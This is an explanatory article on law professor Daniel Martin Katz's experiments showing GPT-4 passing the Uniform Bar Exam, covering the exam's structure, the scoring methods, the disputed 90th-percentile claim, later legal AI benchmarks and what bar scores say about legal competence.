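# Daniel Martin Katz on how fast AI is gaining legal competence

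## Katz and the bar exam experiments

Daniel Martin Katz is a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law who applies computing and statistics to law. In March 2023 he and three co-authors reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the two-day test that many US states require of new lawyers. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary English. A few months earlier Katz had tested an older OpenAI model, which failed the multiple-choice half of the exam. Starting from these two experiments, he has argued that language models are quickly becoming useful for legal work.

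### Career and companies

Katz joined Chicago-Kent, the law school of the Illinois Institute of Technology, in 2015 and directs its Law Lab, according to his Chicago-Kent College of Law faculty profile, *Daniel Martin Katz*. He holds a law degree and a doctorate in political science and public policy, both from the University of Michigan. He is an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, and has taught as a visitor at Bucerius Law School in Germany.

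Katz has done much of his research with Michael Bommarito. Their papers go back to 2009, when they and a co-author mapped the US Supreme Court's decisions as a network. They later measured the complexity of the United States Code, the compilation of federal statutes, and in 2017 they published a method for predicting how the Supreme Court would rule. In 2026 they published a book on AI agents in law and finance, written with Jillian Bommarito.

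Katz also co-founded LexPredict, a legal analytics company that Elevate bought in 2018, and then 273 Ventures, a legal AI company whose other founders include Bommarito. Molander reports in *Financial Times Recognizes Chicago-Kent Law Professor* that the newspaper named him one of the top 20 "legal market shapers" of the past 20 years. She quotes him as saying that the legal sector is "really behind most of the rest of the economy" in its use of technology.

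The related ALEA Institute dates from 2024, according to LLM Reference's *The Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA)*. It openly releases legal data and language models, including the KL3M models, and Katz and the Bommaritos have written papers on KL3M's training data. ALEA also develops FOLIO, an open standard for classifying legal information. In August 2025, it planned to add automatic document tagging by language models, according to Legal Tech News' *Legal Matter Standard Project FOLIO Plans New Features, LLM-Powered Tools* (2025).

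### How the Uniform Bar Exam works

Each US state licenses its own lawyers, but most now share one exam. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* counts 41 jurisdictions that used the UBE in 2025. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces the questions. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) explains that candidates spend 12 hours on the exam and can earn up to 400 points.

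Half of those points, 200, come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 four-option multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, including 25 unscored trial questions. A typical question describes a short invented dispute with extra detail, some of it meant to mislead. In the March 2023 preprint of their study, Katz and colleagues reprint one in which a plaintiff sues a driver from State B in State A over an accident in State C. The driver's only link with State A is a week's vacation there each year. She left the objection that the court had no power over her out of her first answer to the lawsuit, then added it a week later. GPT-4 correctly chose the option that the court should dismiss the case because she lacks "minimum contacts" with State A, over the tempting option that she had given up the objection by waiting.

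The Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) is worth 120 points. Candidates have three hours to answer six questions on legal doctrine from memory. The remaining 80 points come from the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), two 90-minute exercises in a lawyer's everyday work. For each, the candidate receives a file of facts and a small library of statutes and cases, some of them irrelevant, and has to write a document such as a memo to a partner. The candidate must use only the supplied law, even where it contradicts real law.

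The NCBE scores the MBE, while graders in each jurisdiction mark the essays and performance tests, usually out of six. The NCBE then scales the written marks to the MBE and adds the scores together. Jurisdictions generally set no minimum for any one part, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays. When Katz's team tested GPT-4, pass marks ran from 260 in states such as Alabama to 273 in Arizona, with New York and Illinois at 266. Arizona has since lowered its mark to 270, according to the NCBE, and most jurisdictions are switching to a successor exam between July 2026 and July 2028. That exam uses a different scale, from 500 to 750 (NCBE, 2025).

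### The two experiments

The first experiment, in December 2022, covered only the MBE. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, an NCBE practice exam 107 times, varying the wording of the request and the model's settings. With the best combination, the model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly and reached a passing rate only in Evidence and Torts. Bommarito and Katz forecast that a model would pass within 18 months.

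For the second experiment, OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-4, and Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao of the legal AI company Casetext joined as co-authors. This time they tested the model on the whole UBE. Katz told the Financial Times that he wanted a task lawyers would notice, because with a narrow area of law "people wouldn't get their head around it".

The team assembled an exam from official material. The multiple-choice questions came from an NCBE practice test of questions from past exams. The NCBE described the test as its first to mimic a full-length MBE. The six essay questions and two performance tests were from July 2022, the most recent release at the time.

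A model might recall the answers to questions it saw in training, so OpenAI searched its training data for the exam questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and looked for exact matches. They found none for the bar exam. OpenAI acknowledged that the search could miss a slightly reworded copy and that nobody explicitly checked the much smaller dataset from the last stage of training. These gaps matter more for the written questions, which are free on state bar websites, than for the MBE questions, which the NCBE sells.

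The team then gave GPT-4 the questions zero-shot, with no worked examples or extra training for the task. For the MBE, they sent one question at a time, used a program to compare each response with the answer key, and averaged three runs for every combination of prompt and settings.

The written parts needed more preparation. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both gave fuller answers when they received one subquestion at a time, so the team split up every essay question, repeating the full scenario with each subquestion and lightly rewording the subquestion into a complete sentence. They split the performance tests the same way. Each of these tests ran to more than 5,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the public version of ChatGPT could take in only about 4,100, so OpenAI supplied a version with twice the capacity.

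Grading was the least standardized step. Two of the authors, "a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in multiple jurisdictions", read the answers and agreed on a mark out of six for each. They graded against the "representative good answers" that state bars publish, which are real candidates' answers of better than average quality, though not necessarily perfect. They wrote that they debated each mark and tried to err on the low side. They also showed some answers to peers, whose assessments were as high or higher. They called these samples "blinded" in the preprint but "selected" in the published version. Katz and colleagues conceded that they could not reproduce the NCBE's full grading process, and posted all the written answers online for readers to judge.

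### The results

GPT-4 scored 297 points, 24 above the highest pass mark in the country. ChatGPT scored 213 and would have failed everywhere.

| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (multiple choice) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| MEE (essays) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| MPT (performance tests) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI's report gives GPT-4's bar exam score as 298. This score comes from the same test, which OpenAI credits to the same four people, but it reflects the best prompt instead of the average.

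GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both the essays and the performance tests. Its written points match that percentage, with 84 out of 120 for the essays and 56 out of 80 for the performance tests. A human candidate's written marks go through the NCBE's scaling first, so 297 is an estimate of what GPT-4 would have received, not an official score.

On the MBE, GPT-4's accuracy varied a lot by subject. The human figures below are averages that the NCBE reports for students.

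| MBE subject | GPT-4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 88.1% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 65% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 71% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 65% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 72% |
| Torts | 64.9% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 59% |

GPT-4 scored lowest in civil procedure, but that is also the hardest subject for people, and GPT-4 still scored slightly higher than they did. Torts looks like the more serious weakness. GPT-4 had to rank the three most likely answers to each question, and in roughly 15% of the torts questions it left out the correct one. In contracts, the correct answer was nearly always in its top two.

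ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays, where most jurisdictions treat a four as a pass. GPT-4 scored highest on the evidence essay, with 5.0. The question concerned a shooting inside a street gang, and its first part was whether a police detective could testify as an expert on gangs. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions for such testimony: the expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. GPT-4 stated all four and addressed each in turn, citing the detective's six years of investigating gangs and earlier work in a jail's gang unit, and concluded that the court should admit the testimony. ChatGPT's slightly longer answer left out the first condition and began discussing a different rule. GPT-4's answer was also weak on the reliability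 of the detective's methods, offering little beyond the detective's long experience.

GPT-4's errors are plainer in the property essay. One subquestion tested the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old rule that voids certain future rights to property unless they are sure to take effect, if they ever do, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when they were created. GPT-4 misclassified the future right and then misapplied the rule. In the essay on trusts, it had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust set up in a will. Katz and colleagues point out that law students often struggle with the same topics, and that most people who pass the bar make mistakes in their essays. That is a fair defense of the score, but it would not help a client who relied on either answer.

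GPT-4's results on the performance tests surprised the authors, who had expected it to do worse there than on the essays because it would have to set aside what it had learned about real law and work only from the packet. In the first test, a lawyer needed to know which of two fictional states' laws governed the annulment of a marriage. GPT-4 picked the right state and gave reasons. It also correctly said that a court could annul the marriage but have no power to dispose of the couple's property in another state. ChatGPT got both points wrong.

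### Who had a stake in the result

Arredondo was Casetext's co-founder and chief innovation officer and a fellow at CodeX, and Gao was a senior machine learning researcher at the company. Casetext launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, on March 1, 2023. When the exam result came out two weeks later, the company confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported. Casetext then used the study in its marketing. An article on the result argued that lawyers who once thought it irresponsible to trust such a product would soon be thinking "It'd be irresponsible for me not to." Arredondo was more cautious in an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), saying that the technology still needed a lawyer's oversight. He also called GPT-4 the first model "smart enough" to power professional legal products, the kind Casetext sold.

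273 Ventures was Katz and Bommarito's company, and OpenAI had provided access to its model for the test, along with the longer version of ChatGPT and the training-data check. In Illinois Tech's announcement, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Katz said the technology could become a "force multiplier", his term for a tool that lets lawyers or the legal system do much more with the same effort. Casetext's article applied the same phrase to CoCounsel. The published paper discloses the ties to 273 Ventures and Casetext in its list of affiliations, and the preprint thanks OpenAI's staff by name.

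These interests could hardly have affected the multiple-choice half, where an answer key decided the marks, but they could have influenced the written half, which two of the authors graded. Critics later objected to those grades and to the claim that GPT-4 had scored near the 90th percentile. GPT-4 would have passed even if the graders had been fairly generous. They gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts. With 157 points from the MBE and the authors' own way of converting marks, it needed about 3.5 to pass in Arizona and about 3.1 in the states with the lowest passing scores.

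## How fast the models improved, and whether the growth was exponential

Katz argues that progress has been rapid by comparing successive models on the same exam. He made the case most plainly in an interview for *Cutting through the noise* at the end of January 2023. He said that three years earlier, language models scored worse than guessing on the bar exam because they could not process the questions properly. They had since reached 35% and then 50%, so he said their grasp of language was "clearly climbing".

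As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. Successive models scored higher on the same multiple-choice exam.
2. The gains were large and came close together.
3. By late 2022 the best model was only about ten points short of a pass, so a pass was near.
4. Nothing suggested that the gains were about to stop, so models would keep improving after they passed.

A model passed early, and models kept improving, but both could have happened without exponential growth. Other people described the results as exponential.

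### The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

For the GPT-4 study, Katz and colleagues gave the same MBE practice exam to most of the OpenAI models then available.

| Model | MBE accuracy |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

Random guessing among four options gives 25% on average. Ada scored far below that, which fits Katz's remark about models that could not process the questions. The older GPT-2 has no score because it could not handle the prompts consistently. Ada, Babbage and Curie were smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered alongside Davinci, so the first four rows mostly show the effect of size, and the improvement over time starts with Davinci.

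Katz and colleagues describe GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT as a "26% increase", but they mean percentage points (75.7% versus 49.2%, a gap of 26.5 points). In relative terms, GPT-4 answered 54% more questions correctly.

The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. GPT-3.5 scores 45.1% here, but it scored 50.3% in the December 2022 experiment. The older figure was its best result, not an average, and the two experiments used different practice exams. Scores by subject changed even more. In the first experiment GPT-3.5 got 63% in Evidence and 62% in Torts. On the newer exam it got 46% in both, while its criminal law score rose from 35% to 50%. With about 25 questions per subject, swings like these are unsurprising. ChatGPT's four-point lead over GPT-3.5 is smaller than the 5.2-point difference between GPT-3.5's two results, while GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is about five times that difference.

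### The forecast and its outcome

Bommarito and Katz posted their first paper on December 29, 2022. They wrote that it was "quite possible" that a language model would pass "within the next 0-18 months".

The exam results gave Bommarito and Katz some grounds for this. GPT-3.5's best raw score on the MBE was about ten points below the roughly 60% a candidate needed in states such as New York. Its mistakes were also often near misses. It ranked the correct option in its top two 71% of the time and in its top three 88% of the time, against 50% and 75% for random ranking. They reasoned that a model with no knowledge of an area of law would not rank the options this well, so the exam's deliberately confusing wording might explain part of the shortfall.

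For the timing, however, they cited "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4 itself and about Bloom, an openly released family of models. People were evidently already talking about what GPT-4 could do, so the forecast was based partly on early information about the model that later fulfilled it, not only on past scores.

Katz and colleagues gave a different account in the GPT-4 paper, writing that the "rate of performance increase" from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 had strongly suggested a pass within 18 months. Yet according to *Cutting through the noise*, the chart of older models' scores was added later to the first paper.

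OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, eleven weeks after the forecast. The low end of the estimate "proved to be accurate", according to *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar* (2023), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. GPT-4 also exceeded the prediction in the December paper's abstract by passing the whole exam, not only the multiple-choice half.

The predicted window opened at zero months, so a pass could not have come too early to count. The prediction was still bold for its time. Bommarito and Katz admitted that GPT-3.5 had done much better than they expected after two decades of related work. In *Generative A.I. + Law*, slides for a talk that spring, Katz (2023) conceded that a year earlier he would have put a pass many years away.

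Katz repeated the forecast on March 7, 2023, in Illinois Tech's *ChatGPT can almost pass bar exam, but AI won't replace lawyers*, adding "I'll stick by that". This adds little to his record as a forecaster, because he had probably already seen some of GPT-4's exam answers. His team published the graded exam eight days later.

### Does "exponential" fit?

In May 2023 a writer in Bench + Bar of Minnesota, a bar association magazine, described the models' "exponential advancements", citing their rise from the bottom 10% of test-takers to the top 10% in three months. But Katz and his colleagues compared the bar exam scores to "nonlinear improvements" on other tests, which only means that the scores did not rise in a straight line. The word "exponential" does not appear in either bar exam paper, in Katz's remarks in the January interview or in the text of his 2023 slides.

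A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. To test whether the scores did this, it helps to remove the points a model would get by luck. Suppose a model can answer some share of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It will get a quarter of its random picks right, so if its score is *p* percent, the share it can answer is (*p* − 25)/75. For GPT-3, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 this gives about 12, 27, 32 and 68%. The correction is crude, because a model that can rule out one or two options does better than chance on the rest, but it sets the score for pure guessing to zero.

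GPT-3 was available by July 2020 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Over those 28 months the corrected score rose from 12% to 32%, doubling about every 20 months. It then doubled in the three and a half months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the earlier pace would have added only about four points. Taken at face value, these dates show a sudden jump rather than steady exponential growth.

The release dates are a poor guide to the pace of improvement, though. People were already telling anecdotes about GPT-4 when ChatGPT was a month old, so the gap between the two releases is weak evidence of how long OpenAI took to get from one level of ability to the next. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT also came out at almost the same time, so the four scores have only three distinct dates.

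The exam's maximum score also makes it harder to tell whether the growth was exponential. One more doubling after GPT-4 would put the corrected score at an impossible 135%. As models improve, their scores have to level off near 100%, even if their underlying ability keeps growing at the same pace. Such scores usually follow an S-curve, which looks almost exponential at the bottom, is steepest in the middle and flattens at the top. Four scores are too few to tell whether GPT-4 was a one-off jump, a point on the steep part of an S-curve or part of an exponential trend with misleading dates. Telling these apart would take many more models with known development dates, and a test without a maximum score.

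### Bar questions and legal benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

When the GPT-4 paper appeared in a journal in April 2024, Katz and colleagues left open whether newer models would beat GPT-4 on the bar exam and on real legal tasks. Newer models have since beaten it on multiple-choice bar questions. The closest thing to a rerun of Katz's test is in *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), an announcement from Descrybe, a company that sells legal AI. Descrybe tested the models without web access on all 200 questions of the NCBE's MBE Complete Practice Exam, apparently the same exam that GPT-4 took.

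| Model | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 187 | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 184 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 | 88.5% |

The best of these scores is about 18 points above GPT-4's, a smaller gain in three years than GPT-4 made over ChatGPT in a few months. But GPT-4 was only 24 points short of a perfect score, and the share of wrong answers has since fallen by nearly three-quarters. Only one of the 200 questions was missed by all three models, so this exam can hardly measure further progress.

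Descrybe's own product got every question right, which is one reason to be cautious about the announcement. Another is that the exam has been on sale for years, and Descrybe acknowledged that any of the systems might have seen the questions in training.

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, shows a similar pattern. It tests logic and reading rather than law, and the top score is 180. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163. In the paper's own experiment, five of six leading models answered more than 97% of over 1,000 questions correctly. Part of the gain comes from a "thinking phase", in which a model works through a problem before answering. Switching this phase off in two of the models lowered their accuracy by three to eight points. Rewording the prompt made no difference to the leading models. In 2022, by contrast,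 Bommarito and Katz had raised GPT-3.5's score substantially by asking it to rank its top three answers.

Written law exams suggest less improvement. In spring 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B. A year later they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, set to reason for longer. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that it got two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better and was arguably worse, since one of o3's two lowest grades reflected human error. The other was in administrative law, where the Supreme Court had overturned a central precedent after o3's training data ended.

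They cautioned that the plateau might be noise in a small sample. The grading scale could also have caused it, because a model that already earns A+s has little room to show improvement, but that would not explain the B+.

In India, models have done much better on multiple-choice exams than on written ones. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on all four objective exams, by an average of 25 points on the exam for Delhi's higher judicial service. On a written exam on practice and procedure, however, all five graders gave it lower marks than the human answers. Their marks for the human answers ranged from 69 to 98, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On a written exam on advocacy and ethics, three of the five graders preferred the model's answers.

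Harder tests can still separate models that score about the same on short questions. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran ten large models through the same tests for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools. The models scored between 77% and 84% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 mostly short tasks such as spotting the legal issue in a story or interpreting a contract. They scored between 56% and 87% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal AI company Harvey made to test how well AI agents work through tasks in several steps. The model with the highest LegalBench score came last on the agent test.

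Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5, an open model, further training that emphasized legal and other professional work. Its score rose by 3.5 points on LegalBench but by 15 on Harvey's test. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, but the difference suggests that some apparent plateaus come from the choice of test.

These results also bear on Katz's bet, in the January 2023 interview, that models built for law would beat general ones. He and Bommarito had already tried retraining GPT-3.5 on 200 practice questions, and all six retrained versions did worse. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, had modest success with much smaller open models. The better one, Llama 3 8B, peaked at 54% on what they describe as the GPT-4 study's question set after training on 20 questions per subject, and did no better with 225. Thomson Reuters' far larger model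 averaged 78.4% across the legal tests, almost the same as the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3%. So far, legal training has helped most when added to a model that was already strong, and even then it has only matched the best general model.

Katz has since turned from exam scores to AI agents, the subject of his 2026 book. In the outline of a recent talk, *Spot Fabrication and the DIY Era of Legal Tech*, he argues that as coding agents mature, lawyers can build their own software tools "in minutes rather than procuring them over quarters". Exam scores cannot confirm that lawyers can get working tools this quickly. A fair test would time lawyers on real projects and check whether the software they built was good enough to use.

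## What the exam score says about legal competence

People have used GPT-4's exam result to support four different claims:

1. GPT-4 passed the bar exam.
2. It outranked most of the people who take the exam.
3. It can do tasks that lawyers do.
4. Lawyers and clients can trust it to work unsupervised.

Katz makes the first three claims and rejects the fourth. He and his colleagues warn that GPT-4 may invent sources, misread facts or break ethical rules, and they advise keeping a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". GPT-4's pass on the exam has held up well under criticism, but its rank depends heavily on which test-takers it is compared with, and the exam is only indirect evidence about legal work.

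### Where the 90th percentile came from

The claim that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile appeared in several forms in March 2023. The most cautious was a footnote in the draft of Katz's paper, which described GPT-4's combined score as "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers", based on a chart from a recent exam. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept that wording. OpenAI's technical report put the score "in the top 10% of test takers". Illinois Tech announced that GPT-4 had "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", good enough for the 90th percentile. But 75% was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half, and the percentile in the footnote was for its score on the whole exam.

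Neither OpenAI nor the university said which test-takers they meant. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT, tried to find out. Martínez explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, so every such figure is unofficial. The best-known substitutes are charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so GPT-4's 297 falls just short of the 90th. Katz's team cited this benchmark, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023).

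States give the bar exam in February and July, and the February group is weaker because most of its members failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score in the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and about 282 for July. Illinois's pass mark is 266, so GPT-4 outscored nearly 90% of a group in which about half failed. The comparison is also odd because GPT-4's essay questions came from a July exam.

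### How GPT-4 ranks against other groups

Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups, taking its reported score of 298 as given.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who pass | 45 | 69 | 15 |

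The July figures come from another Illinois chart. The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July takers nationally, so Martínez made his own estimate for first-time takers. The NCBE reports that first-time takers average 143.8 points on the MBE. Because the NCBE scales the written half to match the MBE, he assumed the same average for that half, for a total of 287.6.

He also needed to know how widely the scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the pass rate and the pass mark reveal the spread:

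σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The share of people who fail determines *z*, the number of standard deviations the pass mark lies from the average. Martínez used New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and roughly 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

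Of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including all 31 who fail, so it outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but his table lists that figure for a score of 300.

Martínez calls this last group "qualified attorneys", but they are people who recently passed the bar exam, not a sample of working lawyers. They also had little reason to aim for more than a passing score. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares them to military recruits who must run a seven-minute mile to join and so don't train to run a faster one. A high rank on a pass-or-fail exam therefore means less than a high rank on the LSAT, where a better score can get someone into a better law school.

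On these estimates, GPT-4 still outscored most first-time takers, but about three in five rather than the nine in ten that headlines suggested. It outscored slightly fewer than half of those who passed. Martínez put the previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and called the rise to the 62nd impressive.

### Rechecking the score

Martínez also checked whether GPT-4's reported score was correct. For the multiple-choice half, he bought the NCBE's questions and repeated the experiment with more settings and more runs (50 instead of 18). GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original. Such a close replication is rare for results about language models, and it makes the multiple-choice score reliable.

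Martínez then tried different prompts. Katz's team had told GPT-4 to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and had shown it how to lay out its answer. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when Martínez simply asked it to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% when he added several sample questions with worked answers. Those results equal scores of about 150 to 164 on this half of the exam, or the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time takers.

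The better result supports Katz and colleagues' prediction that more careful prompting would help. They had described their test as the low end of what GPT-4 could do. The worse result is relevant to ordinary users, who are unlikely to write a careful prompt. Even with that result, GPT-4 would have passed the whole exam with about 290 points if its written answers were marked correctly.

Martínez had more doubts about those written marks. Bar examiners grade with detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question. They train graders to apply the same standard by having them first mark 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz's team reported no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and the two authors who graded the answers knew a model had written them. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from real candidates in Maryland, but nobody outside the state's bar board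 knows what marks those answers received. The outside lawyers who looked at some of the answers presumably had no rubric or training either.

GPT-4's results on other writing tests added to his suspicion. OpenAI put it at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and between the 8th and 22nd on an advanced high school exam in English literature. Neither result was higher than GPT-3.5's. These tests are weak evidence about the bar exam marks, because they are graded on different things from a bar essay, where a candidate can earn marks for stating a rule and applying it to the facts.

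Martínez conceded that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. That is possible, but two graders would have to overmark nearly every answer by most of a point.

GPT-4's rank is more sensitive to grading errors. If it had scored nine points lower on the written half, its rank on that half would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

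The same sensitivity weakens Martínez's most striking number, the 15th percentile on the essays. He calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed because of strong multiple-choice scores, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

A bigger problem is that the written score of 140 is not a real scaled score. It comes from the paper's simple conversion of marks into points, by which the average first-time taker's 143.8 points would correspond to a mark of about 4.3. If equally strict graders would give real candidates an average mark below GPT-4's 4.2, then GPT-4 was above average on the essays, not below. Martínez's objections to the grading are equally good reasons to distrust a high rank on the essays and a precise low one.

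### Katz and Bommarito's reply

At the end of May 2023, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less since then, so GPT-4 would presumably rank higher against more recent candidates.

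Neither reason resolves the objection about February. Discarding high essay scores lowers GPT-4's score, but the group it is compared with is still weak. The discarded marks could offset that weakness only if they were worth many points. On the July chart, the 90th percentile is at 320 points, 23 more than GPT-4 scored. GPT-4 would have needed an average mark of about 4.9 out of 6 on the written half to gain those points, nearly as high as the 5.0 it got on its best essay.

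The pandemic does not explain the difference between the two charts, because both groups took the exam before it. The July chart, which puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile, dates from 2018. If later candidates were worse, GPT-4 would rank higher against them, but anecdotes are not enough evidence that July scores fell by anything like 23 points.

Katz and Bommarito made a stronger argument when they told Reuters that converting any score to a percentile is difficult because score distributions aren't published, which Martínez also accepts. They could have defended the footnote as an accurate reading of one available chart, but that chart was a poor basis for a claim about test-takers in general.

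Katz and colleagues promised that the final version of the paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding". The main text of the version published in April 2024 gives no percentile for the exam as a whole. It mentions GPT-4's "high MBE percentile" without a number and compares the model's multiple-choice accuracy with a human average of 68%. Martínez's critique is in the list of references, but the main text does not discuss it or explain the difference between February and July. The paper's central claim, that GPT-4 passed in every UBE jurisdiction, does not depend on the percentile.

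### Whether bar questions measure legal work

Even an accurate bar exam score could be a poor measure of legal competence. Martínez points out that the UBE tests general principles rather than any particular state's law, and that practicing lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. Many lawyers already disliked the exam for such reasons. The headline of Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) continued with "maybe this will finally kill the bar exam". On that view, GPT-4's pass is evidence of the exam's flaws more than of GPT-4's legal competence.

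GPT-4 also has an advantage over people, who take the exam from memory. It has absorbed so much text that, in Martínez's view, it effectively takes the exam with the books open. A writer for the research organization RTI was "surprised and disappointed" that it did not get a perfect score. This advantage makes the comparison with people unfair, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that GPT-4 is useful. Lawyers look things up all the time, and a tool that reproduces the rule correctly can save them the trouble.

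A pass is also weaker evidence of untested abilities in a model than in a person. Bar candidates in most states have spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school, and many jurisdictions also require a separate exam on professional responsibility. Someone who can pass probably has other abilities that the exam does not test, such as asking a client for a missing fact. There is no reason to assume that a model that passes also has these abilities, so researchers have to test for them directly.

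Katz cares less about the exam itself than the publicity implied. In Wilkins, *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, he says, "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se." He valued the result because it "crystallizes what is happening" for people: "here's some tasks that lawyers do, and it does it marginally better". That is a sensible reason to use a famous exam as a demonstration, but if the exam only illustrates what GPT-4 can do, the claim that it can do lawyers' tasks needs other support.

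The exam's best evidence of legal competence comes from the MPT, which Katz and colleagues call "a lawyering exercise". It answers two of the objections above, since the candidate does a lawyer's task and gets little help from remembering the law. GPT-4 did about as well on the MPT as on the essays, and it mostly avoided citing plausible outside law that the task did not allow.

Still, the MPT has only two exercises, and the same two authors marked both. The researchers also made the work easier by splitting each exercise into separate questions, running the model four times for the first exercise alone. A junior lawyer would have to organize the whole memo, and would often also have to find the relevant cases and work out which facts were missing, whereas the MPT supplies both the facts and the law.

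AI models did less well on other tests from the same period. Martínez cites law school exams on which GPT-4 earned grades from C- to B in 2023, below the student average, although OpenAI's o3 did much better two years later. Katz had also helped build LexGLUE, a benchmark published in 2022 that tests models on tasks such as sorting contract clauses by type and identifying which human rights a court case concerns. Ilias Chalkidis, its lead author, tested ChatGPT on it in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way to Go for the LexGLUE benchmark* (2023).

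ChatGPT averaged 47.6% on a measure that counts both wrong labels and missed ones. It did better than guessing, and reached 70.2% on contract clauses, but was far from reliable. ChatGPT also failed the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed, so this result is weak evidence about GPT-4. It also received no training examples, so it may have lost points because it didn't know how the benchmark's labels were meant to be applied. But sorting clauses is closer to everyday legal work than most bar questions are, and a model that does it badly would add to a lawyer's work.

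None of these tests could justify letting GPT-4 work alone, and Katz did not use them that way. GPT-4 passed while getting about 49 of the 200 multiple-choice questions wrong. To work safely without supervision, it would have to recognize when it was likely to be wrong and stop or ask for help, which the bar exam does not score. Martínez worried that publicity about the 90th percentile would encourage lawyers, judges and people representing themselves to rely on GPT-4 for work it could not do.

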